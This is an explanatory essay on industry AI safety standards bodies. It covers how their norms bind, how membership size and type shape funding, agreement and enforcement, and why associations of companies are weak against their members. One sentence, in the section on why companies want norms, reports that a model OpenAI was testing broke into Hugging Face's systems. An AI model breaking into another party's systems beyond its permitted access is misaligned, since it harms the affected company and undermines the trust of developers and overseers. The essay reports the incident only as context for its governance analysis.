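# How the Mix of Large and Small Members Affects Industry AI Safety Standards Bodies

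## What is an industry AI safety standards body, and when is a norm binding?

An industry AI safety standards body is an organisation in which companies that build or use artificial intelligence write shared technical or safety norms for their own industry. A norm might set out how to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, when to report an accident, or how much an outside auditor may see. Some standards bodies can punish members that ignore a norm, but many cannot.

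Interest in these bodies grew in 2026. On July 14 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a Frontier AI Standards Body led by the United States. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain that he modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers with industry funding and government supervision. OpenAI later said it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. All three are frontier developers, companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. But Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

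Gomez's complaint is about membership composition, meaning who belongs to a body and how its members differ in size, business, resources and exposure to the norm. How much composition matters depends on the kind of body and on what happens to a member that breaks its norms.

### Five forms of body

Most standards bodies are what organisation researchers call meta-organisations, meaning that their members are organisations rather than people. They vary a good deal in other ways.

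| Form | Who joins | What the body may do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade association | Companies in one industry | Share information, publish good practice, speak for its members | Frontier Model Forum |
| Multi-stakeholder non-profit | Companies together with civil society groups and universities | Bring the parties together and publish guidance | Partnership on AI |
| Foundation with paid membership tiers | Companies that buy a level of membership, with more say at the higher levels | Look after shared software and technical specifications | Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation |
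| Formal standards organisation | National standards bodies, which send experts to committees | Adopt standards through a fixed procedure of drafting, comment and voting | International Organization for Standardization (ISO) |
| Self-regulatory organisation | The firms that the rules cover, often because the law obliges them to join | Write rules, inspect members, discipline and expel them | FINRA |

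The boundaries between kinds of industry body are loose. The Frontier Model Forum is a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for business associations. Its member firms fund it through fees and send representatives to its board. The Linux Foundation has the same tax status but works quite differently. The Forum also doesn't do everything people expect of a trade association. It does not lobby, and works only on good practice, safety science and information sharing.

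A self-regulatory organisation differs from other industry bodies because it has power over a member's business. The Cato Institute describes how people from the industry wrote the rules at FINRA and its predecessors, inspected firms, investigated violations, and disciplined or expelled members. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervised these organisations, reviewed their rules and kept authority over the most important decisions. Lawfare notes that financial regulators have used this arrangement for nearly a century.

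However, an industry group can call itself a standards body without having the power to enforce its rules. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that the three companies plan to launch their body without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Such a body would resemble FINRA in who writes the rules, but it would lack the government agency that backs FINRA when a member refuses to obey.

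### How a norm can bind

A norm is binding if someone can impose a consequence on a member that breaches it, and the member cannot escape that consequence by ignoring it or by leaving the body. Norms meet this test to very different degrees.

Published advice is not binding. On December 4, 2026, King Charles and a group of companies including Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic issued ten principles for AI, one of which is that prudence at the frontier is common sense. According to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), the principles do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. A company that disregards them faces no penalty. Advice can still change behaviour, but only by being useful, most obviously when it saves companies from having to work out a method themselves.

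When a named company makes a public pledge, journalists, customers, employees and politicians can compare its conduct with its promise. A company that breaks its pledge faces embarrassment and whatever follows from it. In September 2026 the heads of several large AI and chip companies signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's findings. They note that the companies already took some of these steps or had promised them before. Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a self-regulatory framework.

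In December the signatories agreed to deadlines of December 31, 2026 for hiring an external auditor and January 31, 2027 for having minimum internal standards in place, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the second date, each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The deadlines make a breach easier to see, since an outsider can check whether a company has hired an auditor on time, but they don't make the consequences any worse. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds the same weakness in earlier pledges, including those that AI companies made at the White House in July 2023 and at the Seoul summit. The companies define safety, judge whether they have achieved it and interpret the results, and no institution can force them to delay or withdraw a product.

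A standards body can enforce a condition of membership itself, by refusing an applicant or expelling a member. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, in a version from 2024, lists several such conditions. A company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must give evidence that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a deployment. It must also support the Forum financially for at least three years. These are real demands, but a company that finds them too heavy can stay out or leave before being expelled, so how strongly they bind it depends on how valuable membership is to it.

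Contracts and certification rely on someone outside the standards body: a customer that buys only from certified suppliers, an insurer, or a cloud platform that sets terms for the models it hosts. A company that doesn't comply loses the sale, the insurance or the access, even if it leaves the standards body. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes an example from the US nuclear industry. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and spread good practice. The industry's mutual insurer uses the inspection results when it sets premiums. It insures only members of the Institute, so an operator that resigned would lose its cover from that insurer.

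*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much this outside leverage adds. It assesses which of twenty ways of monitoring, verifying and controlling AI models in use, such as customer identity checks and off-switches, each kind of authority could use as a main lever. Companies regulating themselves had one, a national regulator had seven, and a cloud platform that controls its customers' access had ten. These are a single researcher's ratings, and they are based on a narrow definition of self-regulation that excludes industry bodies with independent auditors or accredited laboratories, which might do better. The gap is still convincing because a platform can cut off a user on its own authority, whereas a self-regulatory scheme cannot reach a company that never joined.

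A norm is most binding when it is backed by law, because public authorities can fine a company or stop it from doing business whether or not it belongs to a standards body. The industry may still write much of the rule. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes how the European Union's AI Act relies on technical standards and codes of practice, which companies help to shape, to turn broad legal requirements into concrete obligations. A legally binding rule can still be imprecise, and AI providers keep significant discretion over how they interpret and carry out their obligations.

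The legal route is narrower in the United States. Fortune (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Trump administration was considering an AI standards body under the SEC. It calls the SEC the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations, which slightly overstates the case because the Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises a similar organisation for the futures industry. Both agencies' powers concern financial markets, so an AI body would probably need new legislation to have the same force as FINRA.

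A body's form does not determine how strongly its norms bind. An ISO standard is only advice to a company until a customer writes it into a contract or a legislature refers to it in a law. A trade association's suggestion can likewise become a legal duty without any change in wording, and the people who wrote it may have no say in whether that happens.

### Why companies want a norm and avoid its cost

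In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a model it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) reports that the head of Hugging Face called the incident "very weird and unprecedented". The incident may also damage public trust in other AI developers.

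In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 US adults that ended on September 20, 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* adds that 39 per cent thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 per cent in August. The poll shows distrust of AI companies as a group, but it cannot show that the Hugging Face incident caused any of this. The three-point rise could be sampling error, and the public had other reasons to worry that summer. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) reports two experiments and concludes that people judge all AI systems for the bad behaviour of one. This offers some support for the idea that blame for one AI company spreads to others, though people may be more discriminating about companies than about AI systems.

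If trust does rise and fall for the whole industry, then a norm that prevents serious incidents produces a collective good, which is a benefit that reaches every firm whether or not it contributed. Collective goods invite free riding, which means enjoying the good without contributing to it or complying with the norm that produces it. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, expects frontier developers to free ride. Customers can see whether a chatbot makes everyday mistakes, so a company has its own reasons to fix those. But a rare catastrophe would largely damage the reputation of the industry as a whole, so most of the harm from one company cutting corners would fall on its competitors.

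Suppose that ten equal companies could each adopt a safety measure for $10 million a year, and that each adoption saves the industry $30 million in expected losses, or $3 million per company. If all ten adopt it, each company saves $30 million, pays $10 million and comes out $20 million ahead. If one company then quietly drops the measure while the others keep it, its savings fall to $27 million but it pays nothing, so it is $7 million better off. Every company has the same incentive, and if they all act on it, nobody adopts the measure and the entire benefit is lost. The same problem arises whenever a measure costs a company more than its own share of the saving but less than the saving to the whole industry.

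One remedy is a selective good, a benefit that a body gives only to its members and usually funds from their dues. An example would be confidential reports on other companies' near misses. In the calculation above, a members-only benefit worth more than $7 million a year would make it cheaper to stay in and comply, provided that the body withholds it from members that drop the measure. The insurance that only members of the nuclear Institute can buy works similarly. Selective goods differ from elective goods, which are customised services that an association sells for a fee, often to non-members too.

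Coordination can fail for reasons other than free riding. Trout also describes the unilateralist's curse, in which well-meaning developers each decide alone whether a system is safe to release. The more developers there are, the more likely one of them is to misjudge the danger and release a dangerous system. Selective goods do little to prevent honest misjudgements. Sharing information, or barring developers from releasing a system on their own assessment alone, would do more.

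Unlike the ten companies in the example, real companies are not identical. Heterogeneity means difference among members, but the word is of little use unless one says what kind of difference. Members may differ in size. If one company accounted for half the industry and bore half its losses, adopting the measure would cost it $10 million and save it $15 million, so it would adopt the measure even if no one else did. Members may also differ in interest, such as a company that sells chips to every developer and one that sells a single model, or in type of organisation, such as a company and a charity or university. A body can be mixed in one of these ways and uniform in the others. For instance, the planned body of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would begin with three members that are all large, commercial and in the same business.

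### Paying, agreeing and complying

Collective action capacity is a body's ability to get its members to fund, agree on and comply with something that benefits them jointly. The same membership may help with one of these tasks and hinder another.

A standards body needs money for staff, testing and computing power. Hassabis wrote that funding for the new body "would need to be substantial" and would probably come mostly from industry, which is a reason to have very rich members. The members then have to agree on a text. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them, so admitting Cohere might give a body more legitimacy but make drafting harder. Finally, companies have to comply after signing, even though doing so costs money and a competitor may not be complying. A small member may lack the staff to comply with a norm it voted for in good faith, while a large one has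 the resources to comply or to leave the body.

Three wealthy companies might therefore fund a body within weeks and agree on a standard soon afterwards, yet have no way to make a fourth developer outside the body follow it. A body with two hundred members would cover far more of the industry, but perhaps with a standard so weak that members could comply without changing much. Later sections discuss funding, agreement and compliance in turn.

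## Who belongs to the AI bodies, who pays and who votes?

AI already has both small bodies of rich companies and large bodies with a mixed membership. The Frontier Model Forum has six members, all large technology companies or AI developers. The Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after shared software for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user), has more than 300, ranging from Amazon's cloud business to start-ups with a few dozen staff. The Partnership on AI includes companies, charities and universities. The Appia Foundation, which began in June 2026, includes AI developers, manufacturers and firms that assess AI systems.

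The number of members is a poor guide to who runs a body. Every member of the Forum has a representative on its board, but most members of the Agentic AI Foundation have none.

### Six companies in the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The news items in the Forum's *Publications* show no new members since then. The Forum's executive director named the same six companies in testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on June 4, 2026 (Meserole, 2026, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

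To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. For membership purposes, the Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. The comparison can use ordinary performance benchmarks or tests of dangerous abilities.

A developer therefore doesn't need the best model to qualify. Suppose the best model in wide use a year ago scored 70 on a benchmark. A company whose newest model scores 75 would meet the definition, even if the strongest competing model now scores 90. The Forum says it made the definition broad to include more companies that could contribute to its work.

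This makes the short membership list a little surprising. Mistral AI, a French developer, and Cohere both build general-purpose models, but neither belongs to the Forum. They may not meet the capability test, or may not want to join. The test excludes charities, universities and the great majority of companies that merely use AI, so the Forum's members are bound to be similar types of organisation with similar businesses.

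To join the Frontier Model Forum, an applicant must publish safety guidelines, run safety reviews, and support safety research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of how AI affects society. Neither the Forum's membership criteria nor its description of its governance mentions a later check on whether members still meet these conditions, or a procedure for suspending or expelling those that don't.

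Finally, besides its three-year funding commitment, a member has to take part in the Forum's workshops. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) reports operating revenue of $2 million for the 2024 fiscal year and $3 million for 2025. The Forum does not publish a fee scale, but if the six companies paid equal amounts and supplied all the revenue, each would have paid about $500,000 in 2025, a trivial sum for any of them, and expelling one would cost the Forum a sixth of its income.

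The Forum's four founders and philanthropists such as Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn have also paid for research through the AI Safety Fund, a separate $12 million initiative that the Forum now manages. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures whether a model can give practical help with laboratory work on viruses. Company safety teams, regulators and academics can use the test.

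The test is a modest example of a collective good, because Amazon and Meta can also use it although the report does not list them as supporters. The fund began before they joined the Forum.

The Frontier Model Forum's board has one person from each company, and most of them work in policy or public affairs. Anthropic's is its head of global affairs, for instance, and OpenAI's is its head of national security policy. When its four founders announced it, the Forum promised an advisory board drawn from "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives". The Forum's current description of its governance mentions only the executive director and the board of member representatives. It doesn't include a voting rule, so an outsider cannot tell whether four companies could adopt a norm over the objections of the other two.

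The six companies have, however, agreed to exchange sensitive information. In March 2025 they signed an agreement covering three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* sets out:

- weaknesses in models, such as ways around their safeguards
- threats from people trying to steal or tamper with models
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons

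The exchange is a selective good. It also suggests one advantage of a small, uniform body, because a company may be more willing to describe a weakness to five competitors that face the same problem than to 300 organisations, some of which might exploit it. But the agreement is voluntary, and Meserole told Congress that companies still need clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law allows them to share.

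The Forum's written norms are cautious. By the end of July 2026 it had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. Eight of the briefs have "preliminary", "early" or "emerging" in their titles. This caution may reflect how new the science is, but it shows that a body of six similar companies does not necessarily produce firm rules.

### Equal seats in the Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI began in 2016 with grants from Apple, Amazon, Facebook (now Meta), Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft. It calls its members partners, and its report on 2025 lists about 140 of them, including the American Civil Liberties Union, the BBC, UNICEF and many university centres. Only around 25 are companies. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum except Anthropic is on the list.

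An organisation can apply to become a partner in the Partnership on AI at any time, and the board decides whether to accept it. The Partnership's *Transparency and Governance* sets out no test of technical ability and no requirement to publish a safety policy. Partner companies make a charitable contribution every year. In 2025, corporate money made up 53 per cent of the Partnership's revenue and philanthropic money made up the other 47 per cent.

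The bylaws require equal numbers of board directors from companies and non-profit organisations. Companies therefore have half of the seats, which is close to their share of the funding, although they make up less than a fifth of the partners. The rule also prevents companies from outvoting the non-profit directors, however much they contribute.

The Partnership also tries to keep its funders from influencing its findings. It treats corporate contributions as general support, which a donor cannot reserve for a particular project. Directors approve the overall research strategy but do not decide the conclusions of individual projects, which makes it harder for a company to block an unwelcome recommendation. A company that dislikes the Partnership's direction could still stop contributing, and the Partnership would struggle to replace half of its revenue.

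These protections apply to the Partnership's own work and give it no power over what companies do afterwards. This is largely why Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, resigned in 2020 after about a year as a partner. In its resignation letter, Access Now wrote that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership. The organisation had hoped to influence corporate behaviour, but found that the Partnership neither changed member companies' attitudes nor encouraged them to consult civil society systematically.

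Access Now also objected to the Partnership's publications. It wanted firm limits on some uses of AI and a ban on technologies such as facial recognition for mass surveillance, while other partners preferred approaches based on ethics or on weighing risks. Access Now wrote in its letter that the partners' "radically differing views" and lack of consensus led to publications that were not useful for its priorities.

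The two complaints have different implications for how to design a standards body. If companies ignore what a body recommends, adding more charities to its board will not help much, because the companies will still face no consequences. If members want incompatible things, a wide membership is part of the problem, and any text they all accept will disappoint those with the strongest views. Access Now did not complain about how board seats were divided.

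The letter is one departing member's account, and it gives no example of a company ignoring a particular recommendation. That member was also campaigning for a ban, so it was likely to find any compromise unsatisfactory. Other rights groups evidently saw some value in staying or joining, since the 2025 report lists the American Civil Liberties Union and Article 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, as partners. Still, the letter shows that equal representation was not enough to satisfy a member that wanted to change how companies behave.

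### Buying a place in the Agentic AI Foundation

The Linux Foundation (2025), a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, announced the Agentic AI Foundation on December 9, 2025. Its first projects came from three companies. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol, a common method for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a standard format for giving instructions to coding agents, and the payments company Block contributed an agent called goose.

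These projects mainly help different companies' products work together, so the foundation is not primarily a safety body. Its work overlaps with safety, though, because a protocol that lets an agent reach a company's files also affects who can misuse that access. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) lists seven working groups, including ones on security and privacy, identity and trust, and "governance, risk and regulatory alignment".

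Members join at one of four levels. The Agentic AI Foundation charges these dues to organisations that already belong to the Linux Foundation:

| Level | Dues | Say in running the foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat on the governing board |
| Gold | $200,000 | A vote for the holder of one shared board seat |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on number of employees | Can nominate people to committees, but has no board seat |
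| Associate | Free to approved non-profit, academic and government bodies | No vote and no board seat |

Organisations that do not yet belong to the Linux Foundation pay $5,000 to $20,000 more. The silver fee depends on how many people work for a member's ultimate parent company, so a large corporation cannot get the start-up price by joining through a small subsidiary.

The foundation's eight platinum places all went to its founders, and it now marks them as unavailable. *Agentic AI Foundation* (Willison, 2025) lists the founders as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A new company cannot buy a guaranteed seat for $350,000, so power in the foundation depends on having joined early as well as on having money.

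Membership below the top level has grown quickly. In February 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) added 18 gold and 79 silver members, bringing the total to 146. By October 22 it had 305, as the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced at its North American conference. The newcomers vary widely. Gold members include JPMorgan Chase, Huawei and the Gates Foundation. Silver members include Mistral AI and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency that develops technical standards, is an associate.

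The governing board is much less varied. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* listed eight people in July 2026. Seven come from platinum companies, and one, from the online shopping company Shopify, represents the gold members. Block is the only founder without a representative. Five of the eight work for members of the Frontier Model Forum, including the chair, from AWS, and the treasurer, from Google. If each director has one vote, the directors from Forum companies could make a decision without any other votes, even though the foundation has about 50 times as many members as the Forum.

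Gold members get little say for their money. The foundation announced 32 new gold members in 2026: 18 in February, four in May, three in August and seven in October. Shopify was already a gold member, so there are at least 33 if none has left. At the lowest list price they would together pay $6.6 million, more than twice the $2.8 million from the eight platinum members, but they share one seat.

Gold members presumably join for reasons other than voting power. They can chair working groups, see new initiatives and reports early, and meet the foundation's leaders once a year to discuss its direction. Many also sell products that need to work with other companies' agents, so following the discussion closely may be worth $200,000 to them whether or not they can outvote Google.

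The Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* gives an earlier version of the membership terms, which promised platinum members "full voting rights on key governance and policy decisions" but didn't say how large a majority a decision needed. Platinum members also dominate technical decisions. According to Nalley, who chairs the governing board, a Technical Committee with one representative from each platinum member sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals.

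The platinum companies' control has some limits. Anyone can watch the Technical Committee's meetings, and members at every level can join the working groups. Each project also has its own rules for making changes, so a majority on the governing board does not necessarily decide the wording of a protocol. Nalley writes that the foundation exists to stop important AI technologies from developing under "the proprietary control of a few companies". It has moved the Model Context Protocol out of one company's control, but about eight companies still hold authority over the foundation itself.

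Other bodies with paid membership levels also reserve some powers for their top-paying members. At the LF AI & Data Foundation (2024), a sister organisation within the Linux Foundation, general members have representatives on the board, but only premier members can supply the chair or treasurer. The AI Verify Foundation, a Singapore body that develops tools for testing AI systems, aims for consensus under its charter. If its governing committee needs a vote, only the representatives of premier members can vote, with one vote each.

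### Developers and assessors in the Appia Foundation

The Appia Foundation is small for a body that covers several industries. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced it on June 17, 2026 with 13 initial members, none of them a charity or a university. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI develop AI models. Arm designs chips, Ericsson builds telecoms networks and Mastercard processes payments, while Mitsubishi Electric, Omron, Schneider Electric and Siemens make industrial equipment. The other three work in assurance, which means checking AI systems or managing their risks. Armilla AI works in insurance, Naaia in compliance and Nemko in testing and certification.

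Appia plans to write specifications that turn broad international standards into criteria assessors can check. The specifications will come in modules, so a company needs to meet only the ones that apply to its part of the work. If OpenAI showed that a model met one module and Siemens then built the model into factory equipment, Siemens could reuse OpenAI's evidence and test only what it had added.

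That arrangement gives the members different interests in the same specification. A developer wants evidence that is cheap to produce and satisfies every customer. A manufacturer needs the evidence to be thorough because it may have to answer for a fault that began in another company's model. Assurance firms gain business when more companies need an assessment, and Armilla's chief executive said at the launch that shared criteria make AI systems more insurable. A specification that satisfied all three groups would be more credible than one that developers wrote alone, but all three might also accept one that was expensive for non-member companies.

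The launch announcement does not set dues or specify how Appia will allocate seats or votes. If all members had equal votes, the three AI developers would be a small minority. If Appia instead adopted a scheme like the Agentic AI Foundation's, the richest members could take control, and firms such as Naaia could participate but not vote.

### How the bodies compare

The table shows each body's position in late 2026, or the most recent position it has published. "None stated" means the body's published membership or governance terms do not mention such a power.

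| Body | Members | Entry conditions | Dues | Board and votes | Power to suspend or expel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | 6 large companies | Frontier capability, safety record, three years of funding | Member fees, amounts unpublished | One board representative per member, no voting rule published | None stated |
| Partnership on AI, 2016 | About 140, mostly non-profit organisations | Board approval | Yearly contribution from companies | Equal numbers of company and non-profit directors | None stated |
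| Agentic AI Foundation, 2025 | 305 companies, non-profits and public bodies | Payment, or approval for free membership | $0 to $370,000 | A seat for each platinum member, one shared by gold members | None stated |
| Appia Foundation, 2026 | 13 companies at launch | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | None stated |

Only the Frontier Model Forum is both small and uniform. Its members are all very well-funded companies that develop or deploy frontier models. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would start even smaller, with three of the same companies. Appia is also small, but its members have different interests.

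The Partnership on AI and the Agentic AI Foundation both have large, mixed memberships. The Partnership's members vary mainly in type of organisation, and its bylaws extend that variety to its board. The Agentic AI Foundation has members of every size and from many industries, but its board is much less varied, with large technology companies holding most of the seats. Anyone citing its 305 members as evidence that broad bodies can agree on standards would need to show that the other 297 had a real part in the decision.

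Google, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to all four bodies. Anthropic belongs to the Forum and the Agentic AI Foundation but does not appear among the Partnership's partners or Appia's initial members. The largest companies evidently see no need to choose between narrow and broad bodies. They exchange sensitive information in the narrow ones and work on widely used technical standards in the broad ones. Because bodies with different members also take on different tasks, it is risky to credit a body's results to its membership alone.

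No body in the table states that it can punish a member for breaking a safety norm. The Forum can reject an applicant with a poor safety record, a stronger condition than any other body states, but it has not published a way to act against an existing member for the same failing. Appia's specifications could still become binding on suppliers if customers write them into contracts.

Some other AI bodies do claim the power to impose sanctions. The AI Forum of New Zealand's *Charter Document* (2018) has a chapter that gives disciplinary powers to the executive council. The forum is a national association rather than a club of frontier developers, but its charter shows that an AI body can write discipline into its founding rules. The AI Alliance, a group that supports open AI development, sets minimum requirements for projects on matters such as transparency and licensing, and it can withdraw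 its support from a project at its discretion. This sanction applies to a shared project, not to everything a company does.

The PyTorch Foundation looks after widely used software for building AI models. The Linux Foundation's agreement for PyTorch Foundation members requires them to comply with the policies that the governing board adopts. The Linux Foundation can also reject an agreement from a company that owes it money.

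## Why is an association of companies weak against its own members?

Few AI bodies have the power to punish a member. A theory from organisation research suggests that this is a normal result of having companies as members, not an oversight in the drafting of their rules. Two Swedish scholars, Göran Ahrne and Nils Brunsson, set out the theory in a 2005 article and a 2008 book. Earlier theories had mostly assumed that an organisation's members are people. Ahrne and Brunsson argued that meta-organisations, whose members are organisations, work differently and are usually weaker.

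Berkowitz, Brunsson and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Organizations*, restate the theory and name two other defining features. People decide to create meta-organisations, whereas a network can grow out of repeated contact. Membership is also voluntary, so a company can join or leave as it chooses.

### How independent members produce weak rules

A company that joins a standards body remains a complete organisation, with its own board, budget, rules and ways of disciplining staff. Unlike a merger, founding an association adds a new organisation without removing any. When the association adopts a safety norm, nothing changes inside a member company until its own managers act on it.

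The association also competes with its members for autonomy, because every organisation needs to make some decisions of its own to seem relevant. A chess club has no such conflict with its players, because a person who follows the club's rules is still a person. If a standards body could decide when a new model was safe to release, its members would have given up one of the most valuable decisions an AI company makes. If they keep that decision, the body can only advise them.

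Most organisations have far more money than they need to found or join an association. This makes associations easy to start, but it also strengthens the members' position, because they are usually much richer than the association, which depends on them, especially the richest. Any one of the Frontier Model Forum's members could easily pay for the whole Forum.

Berkowitz and colleagues give three reasons why meta-organisations struggle to settle disputes. One is that anyone trying to persuade a company can persuade only the people it sends to meetings. If a policy specialist on the Forum's board became convinced that a rule was necessary, they would still have to convince the executives who decide on releases.

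Voting doesn't settle disputes easily either. One vote each seems obviously fair in a club of people, but much less so when one member is a start-up with 30 employees and another is Google. Nor is it obvious that Google should outvote 100 start-ups because it pays more. Whichever voting rule the association chooses, the losing side can object to the rule as well as the decision.

Expelling a troublesome member can make the association less relevant. If a frontier AI standards body expelled OpenAI, it would lose OpenAI's dues and could no longer claim to set norms for all frontier developers.

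The threat of expulsion is therefore most convincing against small members, even though a large developer's breach could do much more harm. If membership is worth $2 million a year to a company, it will accept a rule that costs it $1 million a year if it believes the body would otherwise expel it, but it will leave before accepting one that costs $5 million. A large developer with its own testing staff may get little from membership, so it has less to lose by leaving, while the body has more to lose if it goes.

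These pressures push associations towards consensus, because a member that has agreed to a rule is less likely to leave over it. They also push associations towards voluntary standards, which leave the final decision to each member. According to Berkowitz and colleagues, meta-organisations often mainly produce standards and other "soft law" for their own members, and the competition for autonomy can make them weak or slow.

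Organisation researchers list five tools for creating order: membership, rules, monitoring, hierarchy and sanctions. Garaudel (2025) notes in *Membership in meta-organizations between organizational membership and inter-organizational relationship* that meta-organisations can rarely use all five. They have little hierarchy, and they often lack the money to monitor members closely or the power to punish them. This makes their choice of members unusually important. Ahrne and Brunsson (2019) add in *The Partial Organization of International Relations* that a body of states may have to avoid one tool to use another.

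The Frontier Model Forum fits this pattern. It has strict entry conditions but no published way of suspending a member. Applicants need the existing members' approval, whereas a member can threaten to leave and deprive the Forum of its money and reputation.

### Why similarity among members matters

Most meta-organisations recruit members that resemble one another, assuming that similar members have similar interests. Resemblance makes consensus easier. A rule on testing frontier models before release would affect Google and OpenAI in roughly the same way, but would affect a bank that only uses their models quite differently. Similar members also share a reputation, so they have a reason to act against a "black sheep", Berkowitz and colleagues' term for a member whose bad behaviour harms the whole group.

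Members that compete with one another want to stand out. Berkowitz and colleagues describe research on an association of cider producers in Quebec that continually had to balance what its members had in common against what set them apart. AI developers face a similar tension, because each benefits if customers trust AI in general but would prefer them to trust its own models most.

Differences in members' size affect how easily an association can discipline them. Suppose three associations each collect $10 million a year in dues. The first has 100 members that pay equal dues, so expelling one costs it $100,000 a year. The second has five members that pay equal dues, so expelling one costs it $2 million a year. In the third, one large company pays half the dues and 100 small companies split the rest equally, so expelling a small member costs $50,000 a year and expelling the large one costs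 $5 million.

Equal size therefore makes rules easy to enforce only when there are many members. The body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning might agree on a norm quickly because its three founders are alike, but losing any of them would badly weaken it. A body with one giant and many small members might enforce its rules on everyone except the giant. Whether a giant member makes up for this by paying for work that benefits everyone is a separate question, which the economist Mancur Olson made famous.

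Mixing types of organisation causes a different problem. Companies and campaign groups may want opposite things from the same norm, as Access Now found in the Partnership on AI, and money doesn't make those aims compatible. Mixed bodies can still form, as in a study of four of them that Berkowitz and colleagues summarise. A few leading organisations first recruited the others, and the members then split into groups by legal form to work out what they wanted before coming together under a common strategy. A mixed AI body might need a similar stage, in which charities and companies settle their own positions before trying to write a norm together.

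### Why companies form bodies with so little power

Companies keep founding associations even though these are weak. *How firms (partially) organize their environment* (Berkowitz and Dumez, 2015) studies the oil and gas industry, where firms have set up a complicated collection of light, incomplete organisations to bring some order to their surroundings. Choosing which of these to join has become a strategy in its own right, partly because membership can make a company look more legitimate. *The Concept of Meta-Organization* (Berkowitz and Dumez, 2016) links the growth of meta-organisations to sustainable development, human rights and corporate responsibility.

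The largest AI companies have also joined several bodies at once. They may even join partly because these bodies are weak, since joining a body with little power over them carries little risk. Berkowitz and colleagues suggest that some companies may join because a collective body blurs responsibility and hides what its members do. They add that few researchers have studied this.

A body with little power over its members can still have a large effect on everyone else. In *Les méta-organisations*, Dumez (2008) treats it as a paradox that meta-organisations are structurally weak yet have powerful social effects, notably in globalisation. This could happen through a technical standard. Once most large companies have adopted it for their own convenience, a newcomer may have to follow it to sell anything, even though nobody has the authority to require it.

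### Who may speak for the members

An association often speaks for its members to governments and the public, which is another thing a company normally does for itself. Garaudel quotes a 2013 study of the European Union by Kerwer, who argued that a meta-organisation claiming to be its members' only representative "implicitly mounts an attack on their autonomy". A company or state is an independent actor partly because it speaks and acts for itself, so Kerwer expected members to refuse to give that up.

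The dispute can be about identity as well as control. Garaudel describes research on organisations for disabled people in Denmark, where members of a joint body found it hard to agree on who should speak for them all. Members that share an ideology may still fail to act together. *Flawed Globalization* (Ahrne and Sörbom, 2020) uses the Socialist International and four European trade unions to explain why parties and unions struggle to act globally.

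The Frontier Model Forum avoids much of this conflict by not lobbying. Google and Meta can take opposite positions on a bill without either contradicting the Forum. A body that negotiated safety rules with the US government would find the conflict harder to avoid, because it would need a single position and its members would have to stop undermining that position in private meetings.

### Three kinds of membership

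Meta-organisations ask different things of their members, so their weaknesses differ. Garaudel distinguishes three "logics of membership", or basic relationships between a member and the body it joins.

| Logic | The member is | The secretariat's role | The body is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | A client | Provides services to individual members | A service provider |
| Representation | A constituent | Speaks to outsiders on the members' behalf | An intermediary |
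| Coordination | A partner | Helps members work together, with little authority over them | A structure for joint work |

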